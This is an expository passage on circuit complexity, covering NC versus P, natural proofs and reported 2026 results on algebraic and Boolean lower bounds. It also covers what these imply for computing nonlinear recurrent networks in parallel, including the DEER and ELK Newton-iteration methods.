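In 2018 Cody Murray and Williams extended this to NQP, where checking a proof takes only $2^{\log^k n}$ steps for some $k$. *Push the ACC0 lower-bound frontier below NQP* notes that nobody has proved the same for NP or P. $\mathrm{ACC}^0$ lies inside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, which is the smallest class in the chain that leads up to NC and P. Extending the method to $\mathrm{TC}^0$ would require a similar algorithm for circuits with majority gates, but the known algorithms handle only circuits with very few wires.

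### The natural proofs barrier

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified a reason why the older methods stop at $\mathrm{TC}^0$. They noticed that most proofs of circuit lower bounds rely on a property that no function with small circuits has but a random function has with reasonable probability. Testing a function for the property takes time polynomial in $2^n$, the length of its truth table. They called such arguments natural proofs. One such property is that the function does not become constant when most of its inputs are fixed at random. Functions with very shallow circuits lack this property.

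A natural proof gives a test that tells random functions apart from functions with small circuits. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to defeat such tests. These functions have small circuits, but nobody without the key should be able to distinguish them from random functions. If sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions have circuits in some class, no natural proof can give a superpolynomial lower bound for that class. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed candidates in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. If these are secure enough, no natural proof can show that a P-complete problem lies outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, or outside NC, which contains $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

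In *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations*, Grewal and Kumar extend one of the older methods to prove that the majority function needs exponential size in a certain class of constant-depth circuits. They describe this class as the least restricted one with such a bound, apart from monotone circuits. But a single $\mathrm{TC}^0$ gate computes majority, so the bound has no consequences for whether NC differs from P.

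The barrier concerns methods of proof, so it is not evidence that NC equals P, but it helps explain why we can infer so little from the lack of a proof. The barrier itself depends on the unproved hardness assumption that the pseudorandom functions are secure. Williams's method avoids the barrier because it uses a specific hard problem in NEXP instead of a property that random functions share.

### The algebraic separations of November 2026

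Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The hard polynomial is the permanent, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) compares the bounds in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that an algebraic circuit for the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix needs size $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$, and OpenAI's gives the exponent $5/4$ instead of $4/3$. Both bounds exceed every polynomial but are far below the best known upper bound of about $2^n$. Aaronson thinks the proofs escape the natural proofs barrier because they end with a diagonalisation, which constructs something that disagrees with every small circuit.

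VP ≠ VNP is a statement about circuit size. The algebraic counterpart of NC = P is true for polynomials of moderate degree, since every small circuit that computes such a polynomial has a shallow equivalent. Separating VP from VNP therefore can't be evidence that small circuits sometimes have to be deep.

A result from the following day bears more directly on depth. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, reports that OpenAI also separated polynomial-size arithmetic formulas from algebraic branching programs, which compute products of many matrices. Polynomial-size formulas are as powerful as arithmetic circuits of logarithmic depth, so the theorem implies that some products of $n$ matrices, whose dimensions grow with $n$, need more than logarithmic arithmetic depth. This is roughly the algebraic version of $\mathrm{NC}^1 \neq \mathrm{L}$, the milder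 of the assumptions used for log-precision networks.

The algebraic results don't carry over to Boolean circuits because an algebraic circuit must produce one exact polynomial. For example, $x^2y$ and $xy$ are different polynomials, but they agree whenever $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1. A Boolean circuit may compute any polynomial that agrees with the right one on bits, or use no polynomial at all. Zhou points out that the step of splitting a polynomial into parts of different degree has no meaning for Boolean functions.

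### A superlinear bound for Boolean circuits

One of OpenAI's papers from 24 November contains a new result about Boolean circuits. The paper proves that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 and, in the course of the proof, gives a lower bound for deciding whether all the words in a list are different. The list has $2^w$ words of $2w$ bits each (1,024 words of 20 bits when $w = 10$), so the input has $N = 2w \cdot 2^w$ bits. Zhou credits Weis with spelling out the consequence for circuits, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Or Zamir and Williams also noticed it.

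The bound holds for circuits whose gates compute any function of at most two bits, whose outputs can feed any number of other gates, and which may come from a separate search for each length. For some constant $\eta > 0$ and every sufficiently large $w$, such a circuit needs

$$\Omega\big(N (\log N)^{\eta}\big)$$

gates. Until then nobody had a bound above linear size for an explicit function in P. Zhou gives the previous record as $4N - O(\log N)$, from earlier in November. Even circuits with both linear size and logarithmic depth had resisted. Leslie Valiant showed decades ago that strong enough bounds for depth-three circuits would rule these out, as *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) recounts, but the required bounds are much stronger than anything proved.

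OpenAI's proof concerns networks of small tables joined by wires, each of which carries a bit. The value of a network is found by multiplying the table entries for each assignment of bits to the inner wires, then adding the products. A circuit can be converted into a network by replacing each gate with a table that contains 1 where the gate's output is correct and 0 elsewhere. For a fixed input, only one assignment gives a nonzero product, so the network gives the same answer as the circuit. The network for a circuit of $s$ gates is only a constant factor larger than $s + N$, so a lower bound for networks also gives one for circuits. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) contains a computer-checked version of this conversion. The proof gives no numerical value for $\eta$.

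A circuit of depth $D$ with two-input gates has at most $2^D - 1$ gates that affect the output. As Zhou notes, the size bound therefore gives a depth of at least

$$\log_2 N + \eta \log_2 \log_2 N - O(1).$$

If $\eta$ were as large as 1, the second term would add about four layers for a million bits. Eduard Nechiporuk's 1966 method gives a higher lower bound on depth for the same function, about $2\log_2 N$.

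Better lower bounds for this function can't separate NC from P, because a shallow circuit can compute it. The circuit compares all pairs of words at once and checks that none match, which takes constant depth if gates accept any number of inputs and $O(\log N)$ depth with two-input gates. The lower bound on size can't grow much either, because a circuit that sorts the words and compares neighbours needs only $O(N \log N)$ gates. Proving NC ≠ P would require a problem in P for which every polynomial-size circuit is deep. For comparison, Zhou lists a size bound of $N^{1+\varepsilon}$ for some problem in NP as an open intermediate goal.

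### Hardness assumptions that failed

In 2026 several hardness assumptions that theorists had trusted also turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from around 2000, was that deciding whether a logical formula with three variables per clause can be true takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. According to Zhou, OpenAI's algorithm takes about

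$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. For a million variables, $\log_2\log_2 n/\sqrt{\log_2 n}$ is about 0.97, so the formula promises almost no saving even at that size. It refutes the hypothesis because the ratio eventually tends to zero.

Two hypotheses about cliques failed as well. A clique is a set of nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. For a fixed size $k$ divisible by three, the standard way to find one uses matrix multiplication. With a matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4, this takes about $n^{3k/4}$ steps on a graph with $n$ nodes. The $k$-Clique Hypothesis was that no algorithm is essentially faster. As Zhou recounts, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Zamir lowered the exponent of $n$ to $(3/4 - c)k$ for some constant $c > 0$ and all sufficiently large $k$. The Hyperclique Hypothesis concerned hypergraphs whose edges each join $r$ nodes, for some fixed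 $r \geq 3$. It held that finding $k$ nodes of which every $r$ form an edge takes essentially $n^k$ steps, as many as trying every set of $k$ nodes. Nick Fischer's algorithm takes about $n^{(1-\varepsilon)k}$ steps, where $\varepsilon > 0$ depends only on $r$.

The evidence for all three hypotheses was much like the main evidence for NC ≠ P, in that many people had looked for a better algorithm and failed. Since the hypotheses were refuted, we should trust that kind of evidence less. But each hypothesis claimed that a known running time was optimal in a precise sense, so a tiny improvement was enough to refute it. NC = P would require a far larger improvement, reducing every polynomial-time computation to polylogarithmic depth.

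The assumption about L, that the known depth of $O(\log^2 n)$ is optimal up to a constant factor, is more vulnerable because a circuit of depth $\log^2 n/\log\log n$ for an L-complete problem would refute it. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis made a similar saving, dividing the exponent by a slowly growing factor, so it is a better reason to doubt this assumption than to doubt NC ≠ P. Such a circuit would not refute the milder assumption $\mathrm{L} \neq \mathrm{NC}^1$, since that would require depth $O(\log n)$.

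Faster algorithms can also lead to lower bounds, as in Williams's method. Zhou notes that OpenAI's paper against the Exponential Time Hypothesis contains a circuit lower bound of $\Omega(N\sqrt{\log N})$, at infinitely many input lengths, for a problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle.

### What Aaronson and Fortnow expect

Aaronson and Fortnow write about P versus NP in these discussions, and neither gives odds on NC versus P. Aaronson lowered the probability of P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Aaronson was most impressed that an AI system had proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication, which had seemed almost as difficult as proving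 P ≠ NP.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow is convinced that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". The post argues that nobody has a good approach to showing that every efficient algorithm fails. Fortnow had noted in *Open No More* (2026), on the same blog, that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it attempted and that none of its October results brought a resolution of P versus NP any closer.

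The two agree almost entirely on which answer is right but disagree about how soon a proof will come. Their confidence that P ≠ NP doesn't transfer directly to NC ≠ P, because as far as anyone knows, either statement could be true without the other. Fortnow's main reason for believing P ≠ NP is that an efficient algorithm would have to find a solution in a mostly unstructured search space. Evaluating a circuit involves no search, only steps that seem to have to happen in order. However, Fortnow's complaint that we have no real way to understand what efficient computation can do applies equally to shallow circuits.

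### What would follow if NC equalled P

If NC equalled P, every nonlinear RNN with polynomial precision would have polynomial-size circuits of depth $O(\log^k n)$, with the same $k$ for all of them. This includes $R$, the network that solves a P-complete problem. The result would shock theorists and would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. It might still be useless for building hardware, since $k$ could be large and the circuits could be enormous. Fortnow similarly points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to be practical.

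Most of the other claims about recurrent networks could survive, because they rest on assumptions that don't require NC ≠ P.

| Assumption | Could it hold if NC = P? | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NC ≠ P | no | some polynomial-precision nonlinear RNN has no polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic depth |
| some problem in L has no circuits of depth $o(\log^2 n)$ | yes | some log-precision nonlinear RNN has none either |
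| $\mathrm{PNC}^1 \neq \mathrm{L}$ | yes | some log-precision nonlinear RNN solves a problem that no linear RNN can |
| $\mathrm{NC}^1 \neq \mathrm{L}$ | yes | some log-precision nonlinear RNN has no circuits of depth $O(\log n)$ |
| $\mathrm{PNC}^1 \neq \mathrm{P}$ | yes | some polynomial-precision nonlinear RNN solves a problem that no linear RNN can |

The last assumption, that $\mathrm{PNC}^1 \neq$ P, is the safest of the five because either NC ≠ P or the assumption about L would imply it. NC ≠ P implies it because $\mathrm{PNC}^1$ lies inside NC. The assumption about L implies it because problems in $\mathrm{PNC}^1$ have circuits of depth $O(\log n \log^* n)$, so a problem in L without circuits of depth $o(\log^2 n)$ would lie outside $\mathrm{PNC}^1$ but inside P.

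## What remains possible even if NC differs from P?

If NC differs from P, then $R$, the recurrent network that solves a P-complete problem, has no uniform circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth. It could still have circuits far shallower than its chain of $n$ steps. The theorem doesn't apply to circuits of more than polynomial size, to circuits that are wrong on some inputs, or to most other networks.

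### Polynomial speedups

NC ≠ P doesn't rule out a depth of $\sqrt n$, because $\sqrt n$ eventually exceeds every power of $\log n$. For a million tokens, that depth would mean 1,000 rounds instead of 1,000,000.

Some P-complete problems are known to have speedups of this kind. In *New Classes for Parallel Complexity* (1986), Vitter and Simons note that theory had treated P-complete problems as not parallelisable, although in practice some of them are. They give parallel algorithms for four such problems. One is the circuit value problem for circuits without NOT gates, in which gates may have many incoming wires. If the circuit has $V$ gates and $E$ wires, a single processor takes $O(E+V)$ steps, and $p$ processors take

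$$O(E/p + V \log p).$$

Suppose the processors evaluate the gates in order and divide each gate's wires among themselves. A gate with $k$ wires takes about $k/p + \log p$ steps, because each processor combines its own share and a tournament merges the results. Summing over all gates gives the formula. With 2,000 gates, a million wires and 512 processors, the total is about 20,000 steps instead of a million. The method helps only when there are many more wires than gates. If each gate has only two wires, the term $V \log p$ is larger than the sequential running time.

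Wide circuits offer another easy speedup. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) discusses square circuits, which have as many gates in each layer as they have layers. Evaluating square circuits is P-complete, but 1,000 processors can evaluate one with a million gates in about 1,000 rounds, one for each layer.

$R$ has no such slack, because each of its steps changes only the tops of a few stacks. Computing $R$ in depth $\sqrt n$ would require a real shortcut through the machine's computation.

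### Why P-completeness doesn't fix the exponent

We can't infer from P-completeness whether such a shortcut exists, because a reduction may make the input much longer. Greenlaw and colleagues give an example in which a reduction turns an input of length $n$ into one of length $n^4$. If a parallel algorithm solves the new problem in time equal to the square root of its input length, solving the original problem this way takes time $\sqrt{n^4} = n^2$. If the original problem has a sequential algorithm with $n^2$ steps, the parallel algorithm is no faster. A polylogarithmic time would have remained polylogarithmic after the reduction, as it did in the construction of $R$.

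The padding used to build $R$ can even make the exponent as small as we like. Suppose a machine needs $m^3$ steps for an input of $m$ symbols. We can attach $m^6$ blanks instead of $m^3$ and have the network count them on extra stacks, rejecting any input with too few. The padded problem is still P-complete because $m^6$ is a polynomial, but the machine now finishes after about $\sqrt n$ steps. With ten symbols, for example, it needs 1,000 steps and the input has a million blanks. A circuit can carry out these steps in sequence in depth $O(\sqrt n)$. More padding gives $n^{1/10}$ or any other fixed positive power, so P-completeness can't imply a depth lower bound of $n^{\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

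Anne Condon introduced strict P-completeness to get the exponents back. Her definition, as Greenlaw and colleagues present it, allows only reductions that don't lengthen the input too much for the running times being compared. Condon proved that a square circuit with about $t$ layers can reproduce any sequential computation of $t$ steps. Such a circuit has about $t^2$ gates, so evaluating it layer by layer takes about $t$ rounds, and nothing has been gained or lost. Now suppose someone could evaluate square circuits with $n$ gates in $n^{0.49}$ rounds. Every computation of $t$ steps would then take about

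$$(t^2)^{0.49} = t^{0.98}$$

rounds, so every problem in P would have a polynomial speedup. If some problem in P has no such speedup, $\sqrt n$ is essentially the best possible time for square circuits. When Greenlaw and colleagues wrote, the only other problem known to be strictly P-complete was a planning problem, for which the exponent is 1/3.

The same reasoning gives a stronger bound for recurrent networks. Let $U$ be a network built like $R$ that simulates a universal machine. Its input is a description of any Turing machine, an input for that machine, and blanks. A universal machine with a fixed number of tapes can simulate $t$ steps of any other machine in $O(t \log t)$ steps, so $U$ needs about $t \log t$ tokens to do the same. If $U$ had uniform polynomial-size circuits of depth $n^{0.99}$, every $t$-step computation by a Turing machine would have such circuits of depth close to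 $t^{0.99}$.

If some problem in P allows no polynomial saving, then $U$ has no uniform polynomial-size circuits of depth $n^{1-\delta}$ for any $\delta > 0$. Uniform polynomial-size circuits for $U$ must then have depth nearly proportional to the number of tokens, at least at infinitely many lengths. This requirement is much closer to what people usually mean when they call a recurrent network inherently sequential.

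But the assumption is stronger than NC ≠ P. It implies NC ≠ P, because polylogarithmic depth would be a polynomial saving, but nobody has proved the converse. As far as anyone knows, NC and P could differ even if $U$ had circuits of depth $\sqrt n$. The assumption is also easier to refute, since circuits of depth $n^{0.999}$ for $U$ would refute it. In that respect it resembles the hypotheses about exact running times that failed in 2026.

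### Known speedups for arbitrary computations

The best evidence for the stronger assumption is that no one knows how to save much time in general with a polynomial amount of hardware. Mak (1995), in *The power of parallel time*, asked whether parallel machines are always faster than sequential ones. By 1997, Mak could reduce $t$ steps to $\varepsilon t + n$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, a constant-factor saving. Ryan Williams, in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits*, improved this to depth $O(t/\log t)$, using polynomial-size circuits whose OR gates can take any number of inputs. For a million steps, this saves a factor of at most about 20, ignoring constant factors.

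An older construction by Ashok Chandra, Larry Stockmeyer and Uzi Vishkin shows how gates with many inputs save depth. A block of four layers of two-input gates with a single output depends on at most 16 wires, so its truth table has at most 65,536 rows. One AND gate for each row in which the output is 1, followed by a single OR gate, can replace the block. This reduces four layers to two, not counting negations. The saving disappears if all gates have two inputs, because an OR of 65,536 wires then takes 16 layers.

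Larger circuits save more. Williams proves a general tradeoff in which circuits of depth $O(d)$ and size

$$t^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(t/d)}$$

can reproduce $t$ steps. At $d = t/\log t$ the size is polynomial. At $d = \sqrt t$, which requires AND gates with many inputs as well, it has grown to $2^{O(\sqrt t)}$.

In 1985, Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa showed that a parallel machine with shared memory can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine in time $O(\sqrt t)$. In 1,000 steps, the head of a one-tape Turing machine can move at most 1,000 cells in either direction, so only 2,001 cells matter. The parallel machine makes a table that lists, for every possible content of those cells, what they contain 1,000 steps later. The table has more than $10^{602}$ entries, but filling it in takes only about 1,000 rounds because each entry has its own processor. After that, 1,000 look-ups cover a million steps.

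This method also requires each look-up to take few layers. With two-input gates, selecting one of $2^{2001}$ entries takes at least 2,001 layers, so 1,000 look-ups would take over two million. For such gates, the best general saving in depth that Greenlaw and colleagues report is a logarithmic factor, even with exponentially many gates. Michael Paterson and Leslie Valiant proved in 1976 that every circuit of size $T$ has an equivalent of depth $O(T/\log T)$, and Dymond and Tompa proved the same for Turing machines that run for $T$ steps. The constructions produce circuits of size $2^{\Omega(T/\log T)}$. Ignoring constants, a million-gate circuit would become one with a depth of about 50,000 and a size of about $2^{50{,}000}$.

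The padded problem that $R$ solves has a much shallower circuit of exponential size. In the earlier example, a circuit description of 1,000 symbols came with a billion blanks. If each symbol is one bit, there are only $2^{1000}$ possible descriptions. A circuit can use ten layers to compare the input with all the descriptions whose answer is yes, and another 1,000 to combine the results. It therefore has 1,010 layers, compared with the network's billion steps, but it needs about $2^{1000}$ gates.

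Even polylogarithmic depth remains possible if the size limit is relaxed. A circuit of depth $\log_2^2 n$ with two-input gates has at most about

$$2^{\log_2^2 n} = n^{\log_2 n}$$

gates that affect the output. This exceeds every polynomial, so as far as anyone knows, $R$ could have such circuits even if NC differs from P. Nobody could build one for long inputs, since the bound for a million tokens is $2^{400}$ gates.

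### Speedups at a million tokens

NC allows depth to grow as any constant power of the logarithm, so at a particular input length, $\sqrt n$ can be much smaller than a polylogarithmic depth. For $n = 2^{20}$, or about a million tokens, $\sqrt n$ is 1,024. The table gives the values of $\log_2^k n$ at that length and the lengths at which Greenlaw and colleagues find that $\sqrt n$ reaches $\log_2^k n$.

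| $k$ | $\log_2^k n$ for $n = 2^{20}$ | Length at which $\sqrt n$ reaches $\log_2^k n$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 400 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 620 million |
| 4 | 160,000 | 13 trillion |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 490 quadrillion |

Ignoring constant factors, a circuit of depth $\log_2^4 n$ would run about 6.5 times faster than the recurrence at this length, and a circuit of depth $\log_2^5 n$ would be slower. Greenlaw and colleagues conclude that among polylogarithmic running times, only those up to $\log^2 n$ are really practical. They suggest that anyone with a $\sqrt n$-time algorithm may not need to look for a polylogarithmic one.

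A problem outside NC may still have very shallow circuits at every practical input length. A depth of $n^{1/10}$ isn't polylogarithmic, but it is only 4 at $n = 2^{20}$ and stays below $\log_2^2 n$ until $n$ is about $2^{143}$. The theorem also doesn't exclude shallow circuits for $R$ on all inputs of up to a trillion tokens.

### Trained networks and typical inputs

$R$'s weights were chosen to make it simulate a machine. A trained network may compute something much easier. For example, if the entries of a ReLU RNN's state never reach zero on any input, the maximum has no effect, so the network is linear and a parallel scan can compute it.

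The theorem does rule out a method that turns the weights of any nonlinear RNN into a shallow circuit of polynomial size, because such a method would also work for $R$. Greenlaw and colleagues make a similar point about software. A highly parallel way to simulate arbitrary Turing machines would amount to an interpreter that could run every program in parallel. At the time, compilers that looked for parallelism in ordinary programs usually sped them up by a factor of no more than five to ten, and occasionally 50.

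The theorem is also about the worst case, so a circuit counts only if it is correct on every input. Suppose we give $R$ an extra token that clears its state. The new network still solves a P-complete problem, because inputs without this token are as hard as before. But if each token independently has a 1% chance of being the clearing token, a circuit can compute the state at every position in parallel by starting from a cleared state 2,000 tokens earlier. For an input of a million tokens, this takes 2,000 sequential steps instead of a million. The result at a position is correct whenever a clearing token occurs in those 2,000 tokens. The chance that none does is about two in a billion at any one position, so the chance of an error anywhere in the million positions is at most 0.2%.

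A trained network might forget its past in a less obvious way. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to parallel Newton methods, calls a related property predictability and describes it as important for both training and deployment.

### Approximate answers

Approximation makes some P-complete problems easier. Bin packing means fitting items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible. A standard algorithm takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each one in the first box with enough room. It uses at most about 11/9 of the smallest possible number of boxes. Greenlaw and colleagues report a proof that finding the packing this algorithm produces is P-complete, but also an NC algorithm that finds a different packing with the same guarantee.

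For other problems, even a very rough approximation is as hard as the exact answer. Suppose an algorithm goes through the nodes of a graph in order and selects each node that isn't joined to one already selected. Deciding whether it selects a given node $v$ is P-complete. Greenlaw and colleagues show that estimating the number of selected nodes is just as hard. They add a large set of new nodes at the end of the order, each joined only to $v$. If the algorithm selects $v$, it selects none of the new nodes, and otherwise it selects them all. With 1,000 original nodes and a million new ones, the total is either at most 1,000 or more than a million, so an estimate within a factor of ten is enough to tell whether the algorithm selected $v$. The same argument works for an estimate within any polynomial factor if enough new nodes are added.

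If NC differs from P, no uniform polynomial-size circuit of polylogarithmic depth can approximate the output of $R$ to within 0.4 on every input. This is because $R$ can end with an output of exactly 1 for yes and 0 for no, so an approximation this close would give the answer. Approximation could still be possible if the circuit may fail on some inputs, or for a network whose outputs vary more smoothly.

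### Other ways to do the same task

The bound for $R$ covers every circuit that gives the same answers, so it also applies to a transformer or a linear RNN meant as an exact replacement. In practice, a replacement may not have to give the same answers. For example, the two bin packing algorithms produce different packings, and either is acceptable.

A parallel algorithm can sometimes reach the same answer as a sequential one without computing the same intermediate results. Greenlaw and colleagues give the example of biconnected components, the parts of a graph that stay connected when any one node is removed. The usual sequential algorithm explores the graph by depth-first search, and the order in which it visits the nodes is P-complete to compute. A parallel algorithm finds the same components in $O(\log n)$ time with $n^2$ processors, without reproducing that order. Similarly, a recurrent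 network's states could be hard to compute in parallel even though its final outputs are easy. Showing that one network performs a task through a long chain of such states therefore doesn't prove that the task is inherently sequential.

### The bound as a practical warning

Some researchers nevertheless read results of this kind as a warning about real models. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They argue that progress on many important tasks requires more sequential steps, and that more parallel computation isn't enough. They answer the objection that P-complete problems are artificial by arguing that such problems arise in simple physical systems. Colliding billiard balls, for example, can carry out any computation, so predicting their motion can be as hard as running an arbitrary program. Liu and colleagues also suspect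 that mathematical question answering and some kinds of sequential decision-making are inherently serial, meaning that no polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic depth can solve them.

These examples make hard cases look less exotic than $R$ does. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case. A parallel algorithm may solve most instances that occur in practice, or approximate the answer well enough. They therefore suggest replacing some serial tasks with coarser ones, such as planning with a limited horizon.

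Liu and colleagues also make some claims that P-completeness doesn't support. One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting this system is P-complete, and they conclude that finding a cell in row $N$ requires simulating every row in turn. However, a cell's value ten rows later depends on only 21 cells, so a table with $2^{21}$ entries, about two million, can move the whole system forward ten rows with one round of look-ups. A million rows then take 100,000 rounds. This saves time only on hardware where a look-up takes less time than ten updates. Nobody knows how to reach polylogarithmic depth, but NC ≠ P doesn't imply that every row has to be computed.

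If NC differs from P, no general method can guarantee polylogarithmic depth with polynomial hardware for every function a nonlinear RNN might learn, and the known general methods save only a logarithmic factor. A developer who wants a larger speedup has to restrict the network before training or find exploitable structure in it afterward. Merrill and colleagues can quantify the extra depth that log-precision networks need at current context lengths, but NC ≠ P gives no such figure for polynomial precision.

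## How can some nonlinear recurrent networks be computed in parallel anyway?

If NC ≠ P, no general method can be fast on all nonlinear RNNs, but one can still be fast on some of them. The parallel Newton method replaces a nonlinear recurrence with a series of linear ones, and a parallel scan can solve each of these in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The number of linear recurrences depends on the network and the input.

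### Guessing every state at once

The method starts by guessing all $n$ states. Call the guesses $g_1, \dots, g_n$, and let $g_0$ be the true starting state $h_0$. Near each guess, a straight line is a good approximation to $f$, so the method replaces each step with

$$h_t = f(g_{t-1}, x_t) + J_t\,(h_{t-1} - g_{t-1}),$$

where $J_t$ is the slope of $f$ at $g_{t-1}$. If the state is a vector, $J_t$ is a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian. The guesses are fixed numbers at this point, so this is a linear RNN, and a scan computes all its states. These states become the new guesses, and the method repeats the process until no state changes by more than a small tolerance. *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length* (2025) uses the same loop for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of random sampling algorithms in which each step depends on the one before.

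Take the recurrence $h_t = x_t - h_{t-1}^2/4$ with $h_0 = 0$, four steps, and every input equal to 1. A simple first guess for each state is $f(0, x_t)$, which is 1 here. The slope at $g$ is $-g/2$, so the line at $g = 1$ is $-\tfrac12 h + \tfrac54$. The first step starts from the true state 0, where the line is the constant 1. Written as pairs, the four linear steps are

$$(0, 1),\ (-\tfrac12, \tfrac54),\ (-\tfrac12, \tfrac54),\ (-\tfrac12, \tfrac54).$$

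The scan merges them into $(0, \tfrac34)$ and $(\tfrac14, \tfrac58)$, then merges those two into $(0, \tfrac{13}{16})$, so the new guess for $h_4$ is 0.8125. The second iteration draws new lines at the new guesses and solves again.

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| after iteration 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.8125 |
| after iteration 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.859375 | 0.81543 |
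| true states | 1 | 0.75 | 0.859375 | 0.81537 |

The error in $h_4$ falls from 0.18 to 0.003 and then to 0.00006. Close to the solution, each new error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, so a few iterations are often enough for ordinary floating-point accuracy.

### Why $n$ iterations are always enough

In the table, each iteration makes at least one more state exactly right, and this holds for every network. Suppose the first $k$ guesses are correct. The first linear step starts from the true $h_0$, so it gives the true $h_1$. If $k \geq 1$, the second step uses the line at $g_1$. Since $g_1 = h_1$, the difference $h_1 - g_1$ is zero, and the step gives $f(h_1, x_2)$, the true $h_2$. The same argument applies at every step up to $k+1$, so all $n$ states are correct after $n$ iterations, whatever the first guess was.

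*Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) proves this and notes that the result doesn't depend on $J_t$, because $J_t$ only multiplies a difference of zero. Replacing $J_t$ with any other finite matrix would still give the right states after $n$ iterations, though convergence might be slower.

Running $n$ iterations of $\log_2 n$ rounds each would take longer than running the network one token at a time, so the method is useful only if it gets close enough much sooner. According to *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, Hyafil and Kung showed in 1975 that parallel processors can't in general do much to speed up recurrences built from rational functions of degree above one. In the example, $h_n$ has degree $2^n$ in $h_0$, so exact arithmetic circuits need depth at least $n$, as they do for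 repeated squaring. The Newton method avoids this limit by approximating $h_n$ instead of computing it exactly.

### From DEER to ELK

Bellen and Zennaro proposed a similar iteration for differential equations in 1989, but without the scan. Two groups combined the iteration and the scan in 2023. One group, Lim, Zhu and colleagues, called the method DEER in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (2023) and tested it on the GRU. An untrained GRU with a one-number state took 8.7 seconds to run a million steps sequentially and 15 milliseconds with DEER. With 64 numbers in the state, DEER was only about 25% faster than sequential computation.

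The advantage shrinks because the scan has to multiply $d \times d$ matrices, which takes about $d^3$ operations per merge. Storing the Jacobians also takes a lot of memory, since they contain about two billion entries for a state of 1,000 numbers and 2,048 tokens. On a smaller problem, Lim and colleagues used DEER to train a GRU to classify recordings of worm movements with 17,984 time steps each, up to 22 times faster than with the sequential method. Training benefits more than evaluation because the backward recurrence is already linear once the states are known, so computing the gradients takes only one scan.

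DEER originally had no guarantee of converging from a bad initial guess. The $n$-iteration proof later guaranteed convergence in exact arithmetic, but floating-point numbers can overflow before the method converges. If many of the slopes exceed 1 in absolute value, their products in the scan grow exponentially. A simple remedy is to reset the overflowing states to zero and continue, which keeps the correct early states but loses progress on the later ones.

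Gonzalez and colleagues addressed computation and stability separately. Quasi-DEER reduces computation by keeping only the diagonal of each Jacobian, so the scan multiplies single numbers. ELK improves stability by penalizing large changes to the guesses in each iteration, which shrinks the slopes in the scan. It computes the result with a parallel version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing state from noisy data. Quasi-ELK combines the diagonal approximation with the penalty.

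| Method | Memory | Arithmetic per iteration | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sequential | $d$ | $nd^2$ in total | very high |
| DEER | $nd^2$ | $nd^3$ | low |
| quasi-DEER | $nd$ | $nd$ | low |
| ELK | $nd^2$ | $nd^3$ | high |
| quasi-ELK | $nd$ | $nd$ | moderate |

(The arithmetic for the parallel methods covers the scan. They also have to evaluate $f$ at every position, which they can do all at once.)

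On the worm data, quasi-DEER needed about twice as many iterations as DEER, but each training step was still 2.5 times faster. In a different test, all the parallel methods were slower than an ordinary sequential loop. Gonzalez and colleagues trained a GRU with three hidden units to generate a noisy sine wave, feeding each output back in as the next input. The sequential loop took 96 milliseconds, quasi-ELK took 221, and DEER took 1,225.

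### When a few iterations are enough

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, found a property of the network that largely explains such differences. It is the largest Lyapunov exponent,

$$\lambda = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac1n \ln \lVert J_n J_{n-1} \cdots J_1 \rVert,$$

which measures the average rate at which a small error in the state grows. For a one-number state, it is the average logarithm of the size of the slope. The tent map has slopes of 2 and −2, so its exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and errors double at each step. In the worked example, the states settle near 0.83, where the slope is about −0.41. The exponent is therefore about −0.88, and errors die out. Gonzalez and colleagues call a network predictable if $\lambda < 0$.

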